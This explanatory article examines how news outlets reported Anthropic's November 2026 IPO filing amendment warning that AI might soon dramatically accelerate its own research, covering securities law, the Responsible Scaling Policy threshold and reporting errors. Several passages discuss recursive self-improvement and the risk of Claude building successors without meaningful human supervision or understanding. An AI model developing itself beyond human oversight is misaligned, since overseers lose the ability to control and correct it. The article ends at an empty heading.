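# How the world's press reported Anthropic's November 2026 warning about AI that speeds up its own development

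## The filing, the safety policy and the threshold

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. It makes Claude, a family of AI models that people use as a chatbot, as a programming assistant and increasingly as an agent, a program that carries out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. Its founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, had worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*, the company has aimed its products mainly at business users.

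In autumn 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. On 2 November it revised the securities filing for that sale, adding that it might soon reach a threshold that its own safety policy sets for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. News outlets in the United States, Russia, France, Singapore and elsewhere reported on the filing, and a version spread online in which the company "admits its product could end humanity". Judging those reports requires knowing how the two documents differ. The law requires the filing, and investors can sue over it, whereas Anthropic wrote the safety policy for itself and can rewrite it.

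### The S-1 and its risk factors

A company that wants to offer shares to the American public normally has to register them first with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates securities markets. The usual form is the S-1, which describes the company's business, finances, ownership and risks. Most of it doubles as the prospectus that investors receive. Since 1933, federal securities law has relied on companies to disclose what matters to investors, who then decide for themselves whether to buy. The SEC does not judge whether the shares are a good investment.

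Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft of its S-1 on 1 June 2026, which gave it the option of going public after the agency's review. It filed the S-1 publicly on 26 October. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a company must publish the form at least 15 days before its roadshow, the meetings where it pitches its shares to investors. Anthropic's *Announcements* gives the start of the roadshow as 10 November, the earliest day the rule allowed.

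The sums involved partly explain the attention. *Anthropic подала заявку на IPO, которое обещает стать рекордным* (2026), a report on the filing by the Russian technology site ServerNews, put revenue at $4.59 billion for 2025 and $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026. Analysts expected the share sale to raise up to $100 billion, a record for the United States. According to the same report, Anthropic has an unusual structure. It is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its managers must balance profit for investors against the public good, and its seven founders get 50.1% of the shareholder vote through a special class of share.

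An amendment, form S-1/A, is a revised version of the S-1. Companies routinely file amendments to answer the SEC's comments, bring in newer financial results or add the share price. Mowshowitz (2026), in the blog commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expected the next amendment to include third-quarter results and the price, and did not find it suspicious that the first version lacked them. Nobody may sell the shares until the registration takes effect, as Anthropic (2026) noted when it announced the filing, and the company can keep revising the document until then. Readers can therefore learn very little from the mere fact that Anthropic filed an amendment on 2 November. An amendment of this kind usually reprints the whole document, so readers have to compare versions to find the few sentences that contain any news.

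The sentences about AI research are among the filing's risk factors. Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on the content of filings, requires a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares a speculative or risky investment. "Material" roughly means important to a reasonable investor deciding whether to buy. The SEC discourages generic warnings that could appear in any company's filing, so a company with unusual risks should list them.

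Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers of the shares sue if the registration document contained an untrue statement of a material fact, or misled them by omitting one. Good faith is almost no defence for the company itself. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated properly, which gives them a reason to want more warnings. Listed companies have some statutory protection for their forecasts, but it does not cover an initial public offering.

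In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors pursue a case alleging that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had described a problem in its risk factors as something that might happen when it already had. If a risk that a company lists has already occurred, the company therefore has a legal reason to say so.

Companies list even remote dangers because including a risk does them little harm and omitting one can do them a lot, so a risk's appearance on the list is weak evidence of how likely the company thinks it is. A statement that something has happened, or that the company expects something soon, deserves more weight because it is a claim about facts or the company's own beliefs, and investors can sue over it if it turns out to be false.

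ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) pointed out that companies typically warn about competition, demand and the supply of talent, whereas Anthropic gave about 90 of roughly 300 pages to risk and included a passage on "existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz, however, thought that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and was trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible. These readings are compatible because ABC News focused on the length of the list, while Mowshowitz focused on how little of it dealt with existential risk.

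### AI that assists research and AI that designs its successor

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems building better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. In its full form, no human directs the work. In June 2026, five months before the amendment, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark that drew on the company's internal data. They wrote that full RSI had not arrived and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions were ready for.

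Other people use the term more loosely. Scientific American, reporting on the essay, described systems that design and build their successors "with little human input". Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quoted a post that described new versions of Claude arriving "without human involvement". *RSI Is the New AGI* quoted OpenAI as reporting "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in the systems that existed at the time. A headline about AI that improves itself could refer to any of these.

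The most useful distinction is between AI that assists research and AI that designs its successor alone. Anthropic's own evidence from the first half of 2026 is of AI that assists, though some of it comes close to the line. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark themselves thought this figure almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity. In one experiment, a group of Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours of work, using about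 $18,000 of computing.

Within the experiment, the AI did the research by itself, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Choosing what to work on and deciding which results to trust were still mostly human jobs. Favaro and Clark thought that in the most likely near future, AI would do most of the development work while people continued to set the direction. They treated full recursive self-improvement as a separate scenario, the one they understood least.

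The S-1 presents the loop to investors as both a selling point and a danger. On Mowshowitz's reading, recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company argues in the filing that it will lose to its rivals without it.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

The threshold at issue in November comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance.

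Anthropic loosened that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

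Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, appears to have applied throughout the events of November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article with an AI system as co-author, still linked to that version on 12 November and reported that the newest dated entry on Anthropic's policy page was a risk report from August.

### The AI research threshold

In version 3.4, the relevant entry is headed "Automated R&D in key domains". It covers AI that can fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Examples include energy, robotics and weapons. For now, Anthropic tests only for this ability in AI research, partly because progress there is easier to assess and partly because faster progress in AI could quickly speed up all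 the other fields.

There are two ways to meet the threshold, and either is enough.

The first is that Anthropic's models could replace every research scientist and research engineer at the company at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. On the natural reading, a model that did all of their work for four times the payroll would qualify, but one that did nearly all of it for very little money would not.

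The second is acceleration, and this is the route that mattered in November. It has several parts:

- Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the baseline rate.
- It must be plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
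- The trend must look likely, if it continues, to lead to still greater acceleration.

The new pace has to be double both of Anthropic's baselines, which makes the test stricter than it first appears. One baseline is the rate Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to AI research. The other is the fastest rate it has seen sustained under those conditions over at least three generations of models.

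Suppose an index of AI capability normally rises 10 points a year without much help from AI, and its fastest sustained rise under those conditions was also 10 points a year. The threshold is then 20 points.

- If the index rises 19 points, the pace test fails, however much of the rise is due to AI.
- If it rises 20 points, the pace test succeeds. But if extra staff and computing alone explain the increase, the threshold is still not met.
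- If it rises 20 points and automated research plausibly explains a substantial part of that, the threshold is met, provided the trend also points to further acceleration. A one-off jump would not do.
- If it rises only 14 points this year but Anthropic expects 20 from its coming models, the threshold can be met already, because an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one.
- If progress without AI would have slumped to 5 points and AI keeps it at 10, the threshold is not met, even though AI has doubled the pace relative to what would otherwise have happened.

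Anthropic rewrote the definition in July because of the last case. In the policy's changelog, the company explains that if AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes, there is a strong argument for expecting steady progress rather than a take-off. The threshold is "intended to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", but Anthropic concedes in the same entry that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The company had already revised the wording once, in April.

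The word "onset" matters because a company could meet the threshold by the acceleration route while people still chose every research direction and approved every training run. A report that Anthropic is about to meet the threshold therefore doesn't imply that Claude is about to build its successor alone.

The clean line between 19 and 20 points also makes the real test look more precise than it is. Anthropic does not name an index in its definition or put a percentage on "substantial". Much of AI progress also multiplies rather than adds. In the policy's example, computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective scale grows ninefold. Doubling that rate means making two such years of progress in one, which is a gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold, not 18-fold. If each 10 points on the invented index stood for a ninefold gain, 19 points would be about 65-fold,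 which is very large for one year but still below the threshold.

The policy also distinguishes doubling the rate of progress from doubling researchers' productivity, a distinction easily lost in a news story, since "doubling inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress". Researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for the same chips to run their experiments. Favaro and Clark make a related point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. If AI makes half of a project's work four times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the project takes 62.5% of the original time, so it runs 1.6 times as fast. For the whole project to go twice as fast, AI would have to make two-thirds of the work four times as fast.

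When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as they would have without AI. The company suspected that the true figure was somewhat lower. Its August risk report, which Zinner quotes, put the acceleration of progress at "less than a factor of 2". Staff output and the pace of progress are different quantities, so a journalist could not take the fourfold figure as proof that the threshold had been passed by a wide margin.

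Anthropic decides whether it has met the threshold, and meeting it does not oblige the company to stop. Under the policy, it then plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for signs of trouble, pursue ambitious security research, test its models' behaviour systematically, and publish risk reports with at least one outside reviewer. It commits to delaying development if it has a clear lead, with no competitor about to produce a comparable model. It also commits to a delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, while Anthropic's own precautions fall short of theirs. Otherwise it would "strongly consider" a pause. The nonprofit evaluator METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data that autumn, calls the threshold an "early warning threshold" in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's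 Risk Report* (2026). METR considered it plausible that models from July had already crossed it while the catastrophic risk from them was still low.

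## 2 November 2026: what Anthropic added to the filing

Most of Anthropic's changes on 2 November were financial. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) replaced accounts that ended in June with accounts that ran to the end of September. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that third-quarter revenue rose to $16.96 billion from $11.56 billion the quarter before, but that an operating profit of $974 million had turned into an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic also disclosed about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. It had left that total blank in October. The price range and the number of shares were still missing.

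Other edits were much smaller. According to the cover page of the October version of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company would create a special class of employee shares "upon" completion of the share sale. The November version changed "upon" to "immediately prior to". The November warning was a similarly small edit, a few sentences among the risk factors.

Zinner quotes the October and November wording of the most important sentence, and press reports quote or translate the rest. Five statements matter for judging the coverage. The first two are clearly new. The third was probably added with the second, because it refers back to "this threshold". Reporters attributed the fourth and fifth to the amended filing but didn't show whether the October version had them.

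### The acceleration that Anthropic missed

In October, Anthropic warned investors that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration in its rate of development until afterwards. A week later it wrote that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration in time, and it kept the warning about the future.

Сизов (2026) translates two consecutive sentences from the filing in *Anthropic підійшов дуже близько до створення самозбудованого ШІ*, a Ukrainian version of a report by the American technology site TechCrunch. In the first, Anthropic warns that its growing use of AI in research could advance its models' capabilities faster than it can develop, check and introduce matching safety measures. In the second, it says that as a result it has missed an acceleration before and may miss another.

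This is the firmest of the five statements, because it is the only one about something that has already happened. It concerns the company's rate of development, not a model that surprised its makers with new abilities. Сизов's summary, in which Anthropic failed to recognise leaps in the capabilities of new models, does not make this distinction clear. Anthropic changed its description between 26 October and 2 November, but the speed-up could have happened long before.

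Anthropic does not say which acceleration it means. An obvious candidate is a speed-up in 2025 that the company discussed in its August risk report. In the passage that Zinner quotes, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused that speed-up, though it believed that its models had since become "a key factor" in keeping the faster trends going. This does not fit well with the filing, where "as a result" refers to the use of AI. Anthropic may have meant a later episode, or its lawyers may have joined two sentences loosely.

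### Why acceleration shows up late

A lagging indicator shows a change only after it has happened. Unemployment is the textbook example, since it often keeps rising for months after a recession ends. Benchmark scores also lag. As Zinner points out, by the time scores start to climb faster, the research behind the models being tested is already finished.

The delay can be long even if the company measures everything carefully. Suppose an imaginary index of AI capability normally rises 10 points a year, and Anthropic releases a model every three months, each 2.5 points better than the last. On 1 January, research doubles in speed. Training and testing take three months, so the model released at the end of March contains only the previous year's research and scores exactly on the old trend. The June model benefits from one quarter of faster research and scores 2.5 points above the trend. If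 scores vary by 3 points either way for unrelated reasons, that result could easily be luck. The September model scores 5 points above the trend, which is much harder to attribute to luck, but by then research has been faster for nine months.

Even in September, the company would know only that progress had sped up. To apply the AI research threshold, it would still have to work out how much of the change came from AI and how much from extra chips or staff. Benchmarks also become less useful as scores rise, because a test on which models already score 95% leaves almost no room for faster progress to show.

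The alternative is to rely on leading indicators, such as how quickly researchers now finish their projects. These change earlier, but someone has to estimate how much the changes will eventually add to a finished model's capabilities. Anthropic based its August estimate of the acceleration on leading indicators.

Even a careful company could miss the start of an acceleration, so the admission isn't strong evidence of carelessness. But it does weaken any reassurance Anthropic draws from its existing models, because their scores could stay close to the old trend even if research on their successors has already sped up.

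### When a hypothetical risk misleads investors

Two rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, suggest a legal reason for the change from "may not" to "have in the past not".

The first is the Alphabet case of 2021. In 2018 Google found that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside developers for about three years. Its parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors in general terms that security problems could damage the business. In two quarterly reports after the discovery, it told them that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the bug in October 2018, the share price fell and investors sued. The Ninth Circuit allowed the central claims to proceed, even though Google had fixed the bug before the quarterly reports came out. It reasoned that a warning about what could happen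 may mislead readers if it gives no hint that the thing has already happened.

The Facebook case of 2023 went further. Facebook had warned in its annual report for 2016 that outsiders might gain improper access to users' data. According to the investors, it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. Facebook argued that the risk was still in the future because its business had not yet suffered. The court rejected this argument because the improper access had already occurred, whether or not it had harmed the business. Facebook appealed to the Supreme Court, which heard the case in November 2024 and then dismissed it without deciding it, so the ruling stands.

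Both courts ruled only on whether the lawsuits could go ahead, and neither found that the company had deceived anyone. Some other courts have been more lenient. In a 2015 case against the restaurant company Yum! Brands, the Sixth Circuit treated risk factors as warnings about the future that need not describe the present. The investors in the Alphabet and Facebook cases sued under the general anti-fraud rule, which requires proof of intent or serious recklessness. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue under Section 11, which requires neither, so Anthropic had more reason for caution than Alphabet or Facebook did.

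Anthropic's October sentence looks like wording that these rulings make risky. If the company had already missed an acceleration, "may not identify" presented a past event as a possibility, and the November edit corrected this. That explanation is an inference, because Anthropic has not said why it changed the sentence. A question from SEC staff, a new look at internal data, or a more careful lawyer could have prompted the edit. The SEC normally publishes its correspondence with a company some weeks after the registration takes effect, and those letters may show whether its staff asked about the sentence.

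If the legal explanation is right, the edit is weak evidence that Anthropic became more worried during the week. It would still be good evidence that the acceleration took place, because a company has little to gain from telling investors about a lapse that never happened.

### The threshold "may imminently" arrive

The second statement produced most of the headlines. Rijo quotes Anthropic as saying that, based on its internal estimates and its expectations for future models, it "may imminently meet" the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". This is the RSP's acceleration test, which requires, roughly, that AI help double the pace of progress.

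"Imminently" is a strong word for a securities filing, but Anthropic hedged it heavily. The company wrote that it *may* meet the definition. It relied on estimates and expectations rather than results, as the RSP allows, and the expectations concerned models it had not yet released. The sentence is therefore best read as a report of what the company believed about its near future.

The law treats such beliefs differently from plain facts. In Omnicare (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration document is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. Investors who sued would have to show that the company did not hold the opinion, that its statement of the opinion included a false fact, or that it left out facts about the opinion's basis that a reasonable reader would have needed. Anthropic would therefore not be liable merely because the acceleration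 never came, but it could be if it had no real estimates behind the word "imminently".

凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese report on the amendment, objects that a share-sale document also serves as publicity, so its talk of self-improving models may be a sales pitch. This is partly plausible, because a company that expects to double its rate of progress sounds like a good investment, whatever heading the claim appears under. The objection is weaker against the first statement, where Anthropic admits it overlooked something important about its own research.

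The third statement limits the second. "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold," Anthropic wrote, adding that it was still assessing the underlying data. The two statements are compatible, since the second concerns expected models and the third concerns existing ones. But designation is a formal decision by the company, and not having made it does not show that the models fall below the threshold. With the assessment still open and much of the evidence arriving late, the sentence is only modestly reassuring. Anthropic removed it eight days later, in the second amendment.

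### Claude without human supervision

The fourth statement concerns full RSI, which lies beyond the threshold. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*, reports that Anthropic "does not anticipate being able to safely use Claude" to design and build successive generations of frontier models by itself, without "meaningful human supervision or understanding". The company adds that this applies if and when such use becomes technically possible, so it is not telling investors that Claude can already do this.

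The sentence is a forecast about safety, not a promise never to try. A company could make that forecast sincerely and later take the risk anyway, perhaps because a competitor had. 凤凰网 describes the passage as a commitment to keep people involved for the foreseeable future, which is more than the English wording supports.

The phrase "supervision or understanding" covers two ways of losing control. Researchers could approve every training run that Claude proposes without understanding why Claude proposed it. They could also be able to understand each step but have no time to review it, because the system takes thousands of steps a day. Zinner quotes a related passage of the filing, in which Anthropic warns that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as it uses Claude to speed up its work.

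The addition is in tension with the business plan. Mowshowitz had read the October filing as a plan for "closing the loop", and thought at the time that Anthropic was downplaying the danger "quite a lot". In June, Anthropic had used "closing the loop" for an undated future stage at which Claude would continuously improve Claude. Investors could therefore read that the company's success depended on closing the loop, and also that it did not expect to be able to close it safely without people involved. Both can be true if people stay in charge of a much faster process, but by Amdahl's law, human checks would then increasingly limit its speed.

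In the fifth statement, Anthropic responds that it is considering updates to the RSP that would keep humans in control of its frontier model development. The updates could, for example, require people to approve certain research decisions, such as starting a large training run. Saying it is "considering" updates commits Anthropic to very little, and Hunt notes that the filing gives no date for any change. Any new rule in the RSP would also apply only to Anthropic, not to its competitors.

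### What the code figures measure

Anthropic had already given investors figures on how much of its programming Claude does in the October filing, so these were not part of the November warning. Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026) that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that the daily amount of code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

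The direction of both figures fits what Anthropic had published in June, when Claude's share of merged code was above 80%. The company's account of how its staff use Claude also fits. From 2023, people copied short snippets from a chatbot. In 2025 and 2026, coding agents began to edit whole files, and by June 2026 agents could run code and delegate hours of work to other agents.

The two figures are odd when taken together, though. Suppose an engineer contributed 1 unit of code a day in 2024 and contributes 45 now, with Claude writing 90% of it. The engineer would then write the other 4.5 units, more than four times their entire output in 2024, even though engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line. If engineers write only as much as they did in 2024, Claude's share must be 44 out of 45, or about 98%, which is consistent with "over 90%". The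 two figures may also count different things. If a "contribution" is one submitted change of any size, a two-line human correction counts as much as a 5,000-line program by Claude.

Treating the volume of code as a measure of research progress would be a bigger mistake. In June, Anthropic put output per engineer at eight times the earlier level, giving the baseline as 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another. A rise from eight to 45 is more than fivefold within a few months. The figures may not be strictly comparable, but if the volume of code tracked progress even roughly, Anthropic would have passed a doubling long before November, and the company was still describing a doubling as something it might reach soon.

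The volume of code grows faster than research progress, partly because code now takes so little effort to produce. An engineer who can get a program with a short request will ask for tests, dashboards and throwaway experiments that nobody would have bothered to write in 2024. Much of this is useful, and some of it surely does speed up research. But a research team wants to learn which ideas make a better model, and a ten-line change to the training method can matter more than 100,000 lines of supporting software. The figures do show that Claude has taken over most of the coding at Anthropic, which is one input to research.

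### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic did not put a date on "imminently", name the future models behind its expectations, or say how large a speed-up it expected from them. A reader therefore cannot tell from the filing whether Anthropic expected to exceed the threshold by a little or a lot, or whether that expectation rested mostly on one unreleased model. Zinner found the same omissions in the version of 10 November.

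Anthropic's admission that it missed a past acceleration contains just as little detail. The company does not say when the acceleration began, how large it was, or how long it took to notice. Those details would have been particularly useful, because a delay of three weeks and a delay of nine months have very different implications for a policy that relies on the company noticing in time. Hunt similarly complains that the filing does not give the specific evidence behind Anthropic's forecast.

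Anthropic may have ordinary reasons for not saying more. Details of unreleased models are trade secrets, and a company about to sell shares will not want to publish a precise forecast that buyers could later hold against it. The SEC does not supply the missing information either, and the cover page states that the agency has not passed judgement on the accuracy or adequacy of the prospectus.

### Five points for judging the reports

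1. Anthropic admitted that it had, at some point in the past, failed to notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. It did not report that a model had surprised it.
2. It expected that it might meet the AI research threshold imminently, on the basis of estimates and expectations for future models. A report that turns this into imminent full RSI has swapped one definition for another.
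3. On 2 November it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, and it was still assessing the data. An account that leaves this out makes the second point sound like news of something already built.
4. Anthropic did not expect to be able to let Claude design successive frontier models safely without meaningful human supervision or understanding. "Claude can now do this" and "Anthropic has promised never to do this" are both wrong.
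5. It was considering changes to its policy to keep humans in control. It had not adopted any, and it gave no date.

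## The first reports in the United States

Within hours of the filing on 2 November, one-line alerts about it were circulating on X. Several accounts run by CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, posted the same line in capital letters. Financial news agencies use capitals for the flashes they send to traders before a full story is ready. Many accounts on X repost those flashes without credit, and CGTN may have done the same. It could also have written the line itself and posted it from each account. Either way, the posts are a single report, and their number doesn't make it more credible.

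A one-line report has room for Anthropic's claim but not its conditions. A longer post on X mentioned that the company was talking about future models. Readers who miss that will probably assume the news is about the Claude they can already use, but Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the AI research threshold.

### The financial results

Investors had been waiting for third-quarter results since 26 October, when Anthropic published its S-1 without them, and several newsrooms covered the accounts first. Nolan (2026) reported the results for Fortune at 10:58 a.m. Eastern time in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) appeared at 11:22, and the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) at 12:06.

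Nolan's main point was that growth had slowed. Revenue had risen 47% from the previous quarter, after rising 144% the quarter before. Operating expenses had risen from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, and price cuts and discounts had reduced revenue growth by about $600 million.

Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, but a profit excluding stock-based pay and charitable charges. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on its convertible notes. Fortune led with the slower growth and the operating loss, while the Associated Press led with revenue and the net loss.

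Neither Nolan nor the Associated Press mentioned any part of the November warning: the threshold, the acceleration that Anthropic had missed, or the possible changes to its safety policy.

### TechCrunch and the fine print

TechCrunch argued in an article published the same day that the important part of the amendment was in the fine print of the risk factors. It described Anthropic as "very close" to RSI, which it explained as AI that builds itself. It considered Claude's gains during 2026 a reason to take Anthropic's claim seriously, though sceptics can call the claim marketing.

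The point about the fine print is sound, since so few sentences had changed. The same organization can also express both fear and hope. In its June essay, Anthropic said that AI able to build itself could bring "enormous good for the world" and might also raise the risk of humans losing control.

The argument from Claude's gains is weaker. A better model is probably more useful to researchers, so the gains make Anthropic's forecast less surprising. But extra chips or staff can also greatly improve a model, so Claude's gains don't show how much of the progress came from AI.

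TechCrunch also departed from the filing in two places.

First, it mistook the AI research threshold for Anthropic's definition of RSI. In the June essay, Anthropic defined RSI as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", which is much more than the threshold requires.

TechCrunch had some excuse for this, since the RSP links the threshold to the onset of RSI, and Hunt's headline about the same amendment also used the phrase "RSI threshold". But the amended filing deals with the threshold and the onset of RSI separately.

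Suppose that by the summer of 2027 Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, largely because of Claude, while the company's researchers still choose the experiments and approve the training runs. Anthropic's forecast would have come true, even though its models would not be building their successors on their own. Someone who had read only TechCrunch's version might conclude that Anthropic had been wrong, or had exaggerated to sell shares.

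Anthropic admitted that it had not noticed an acceleration in its AI development until afterwards. In its second departure from Anthropic's account, TechCrunch reported this as a failure to notice leaps in the capabilities of particular models.

A leap and a faster pace of progress can each occur without the other. Suppose four successive models improve on their predecessors by 5, 6, 7 and 8 points on some test. None of them is a leap, since each gain is only a point larger than the last, but the final gain is 60% bigger than the first. A company could test all four perfectly and still be slow to realise that its progress had sped up. If the gains were 5, 5, 12 and 5 points, the third model would be a leap, but the pace would then return to normal.

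Whether Anthropic missed a leap or an acceleration matters for safety. If it missed a leap, it misjudged the abilities of a model it had tested, perhaps before releasing the model to millions of people. The obvious remedy would be better tests. If it missed an acceleration, it had less time than it thought to prepare safety measures for its next models. Better tests would help only a little with that, because test scores lag, and Anthropic would have to monitor the research itself.

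TechCrunch's version is probably the more alarming of the two and certainly the easier to picture. Сизов's Ukrainian version of the article gives the looser summary but also the correct wording, translated from the filing's own sentence about acceleration, so an attentive reader could have spotted the mismatch. TechCrunch also deserves credit for reporting the admission at all. Its article spread more widely than the financial reports, and foreign-language versions repeated its framing.

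### The evening reports

Later that day the warning began to appear in financial stories. At 6:19 p.m. the technology site SiliconANGLE published *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). The report linked to TechCrunch for the safety passage and to a Bloomberg story about revenue of nearly $17 billion.

The safety passage is three sentences long and comes near the end, after the revenue, the competition from Google, the operating loss and the computing contracts. Deutscher first reports that Anthropic is considering human review and approval of certain research tasks, and only then gives the problem this is meant to address, the company's belief that its models "will soon be capable of 'dramatically' accelerating AI development".

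Deutscher also changed the wording. Anthropic had written that it "may imminently meet" a definition, and she left out both the "may" and the definition. Omitting the definition matters more, because "dramatically" is part of a defined term in the RSP, but in quotation marks in a news story it looks like a company's colourful description of its own product. Without the definition, the reader can't tell whether Anthropic means 20% faster or ten times faster.

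Still, Deutscher did not repeat TechCrunch's claim about RSI, though she linked to the article. Her passage does not mention the acceleration that Anthropic had missed. Her report also gets a financial figure wrong, giving the operating loss as $536 million, while Nolan and Rijo both give $567 million. The loose wording about safety may therefore be due more to haste than to any view of the subject.

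Rijo published at 9:25 p.m. Eastern time on PPC Land, a digital marketing trade site that he founded and writes for daily. His headline and opening paragraph were about the quarterly loss, but the warning came in the second paragraph, right after the computing commitments. He kept the hedges when he quoted the threshold sentence, including the internal estimates, the expectations for future models and the reference to the RSP.

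He also put it into plain language, writing that the company's technology "may soon be speeding up its own research", and by enough to "trigger" additional safety rules. This is a good summary because it keeps the "may", makes clear that the subject is the speed of research, and links the threshold to a set of rules. "Trigger" is slightly strong for a voluntary policy, but the sentence doesn't imply that Claude was about to build its successor alone.

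### Whether American reporters neglected the warning

All five of these financial reports led with revenue, losses or computing costs. Fortune and the Associated Press left the warning out, SiliconANGLE put it near the end, and PPC Land put it in the second paragraph. These reports show that the warning got less attention than the financial figures on the first day, but not that the American press ignored it. The sample is small and includes nothing from Reuters, CNBC, the New York Times or the Wall Street Journal, and TechCrunch devoted a whole article to the warning.

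Lack of space explains at most some of the omissions. The Associated Press ran only about 200 words, so its editors had to leave out nearly everything. Nolan's longer report had room for Anthropic's available credit and adjusted operating margin, and Deutscher covered the safety passage in only three sentences.

Indifference to AI risk is an even worse explanation. On 26 October, the same Fortune reporter had devoted an article to the original filing's warnings, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Axios also published one that morning, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), about what it called some of the most extreme risk factors in the history of share offerings. The illustration showed the Earth as a bomb, with Claude's logo on the fuse.

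That earlier coverage probably made the November warning easier to miss. According to Rijo, a first amendment to a filing usually answers comments from SEC staff or updates the accounts, and he classed this one as an update. A reporter with the same expectation would go to the new accounts and assume that the risk factors had already been reported the week before, as most of them had. To find the exception, a reporter had to compare roughly 90 pages of warnings with the previous version and notice a change of a few words.

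If that is what happened, the weaker evidence got the bigger headlines. Human extinction is a far more dramatic subject, but Anthropic only listed it as a risk, whereas it admitted that it had been late to recognize how fast it was moving.

Reports that left out the warning also gave a less complete account of Anthropic's finances, because the threshold and the computing bill affect each other. The Associated Press reported that $70 billion of the company's commitments would fall due within 12 months. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion in a year. Fast growth would make the bill manageable, but growth depends partly on releasing better models on time. If Anthropic held back a model because its safety measures had fallen behind, it would lose revenue and presumably still owe most of the money.

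A short delay would not necessarily ruin Anthropic. By Nolan's figures, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, more than twice that $70 billion. A long delay would be much harder to afford. Investors therefore had a financial reason to care about the threshold. Because the commitments make slowing down more expensive, people worried about safety also had a reason to look at them.

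On 5 November, the Associated Press put the acceleration in a headline, three days after leaving it out of its report on the amendment. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The article said the findings mattered because most of what the public knew about the technology and its risks had come from the AI companies themselves. By that standard, METR's outside estimate was bigger news than a sentence in Anthropic's own filing, even though Anthropic could be sued if that sentence was false.

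## Reports in Russia, France, Singapore and other countries

A Chinese finance portal had published a report on the fine print by 11:23 a.m. on 3 November in Beijing, when it was 10:23 p.m. on 2 November in New York. Sites in Russia, France, Brazil and Poland followed on 3 November, a Ukrainian site on 4 November and a second Russian site on 7 November.

Most of these were technology sites. A journalist outside the United States could work from the filing, which is long, legalistic and in English, from TechCrunch's article about it, or from news agency reports. But the Associated Press left the warning out of its first report, so a newspaper that relied on that report would have printed only the financial results.

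### How TechCrunch's article travelled

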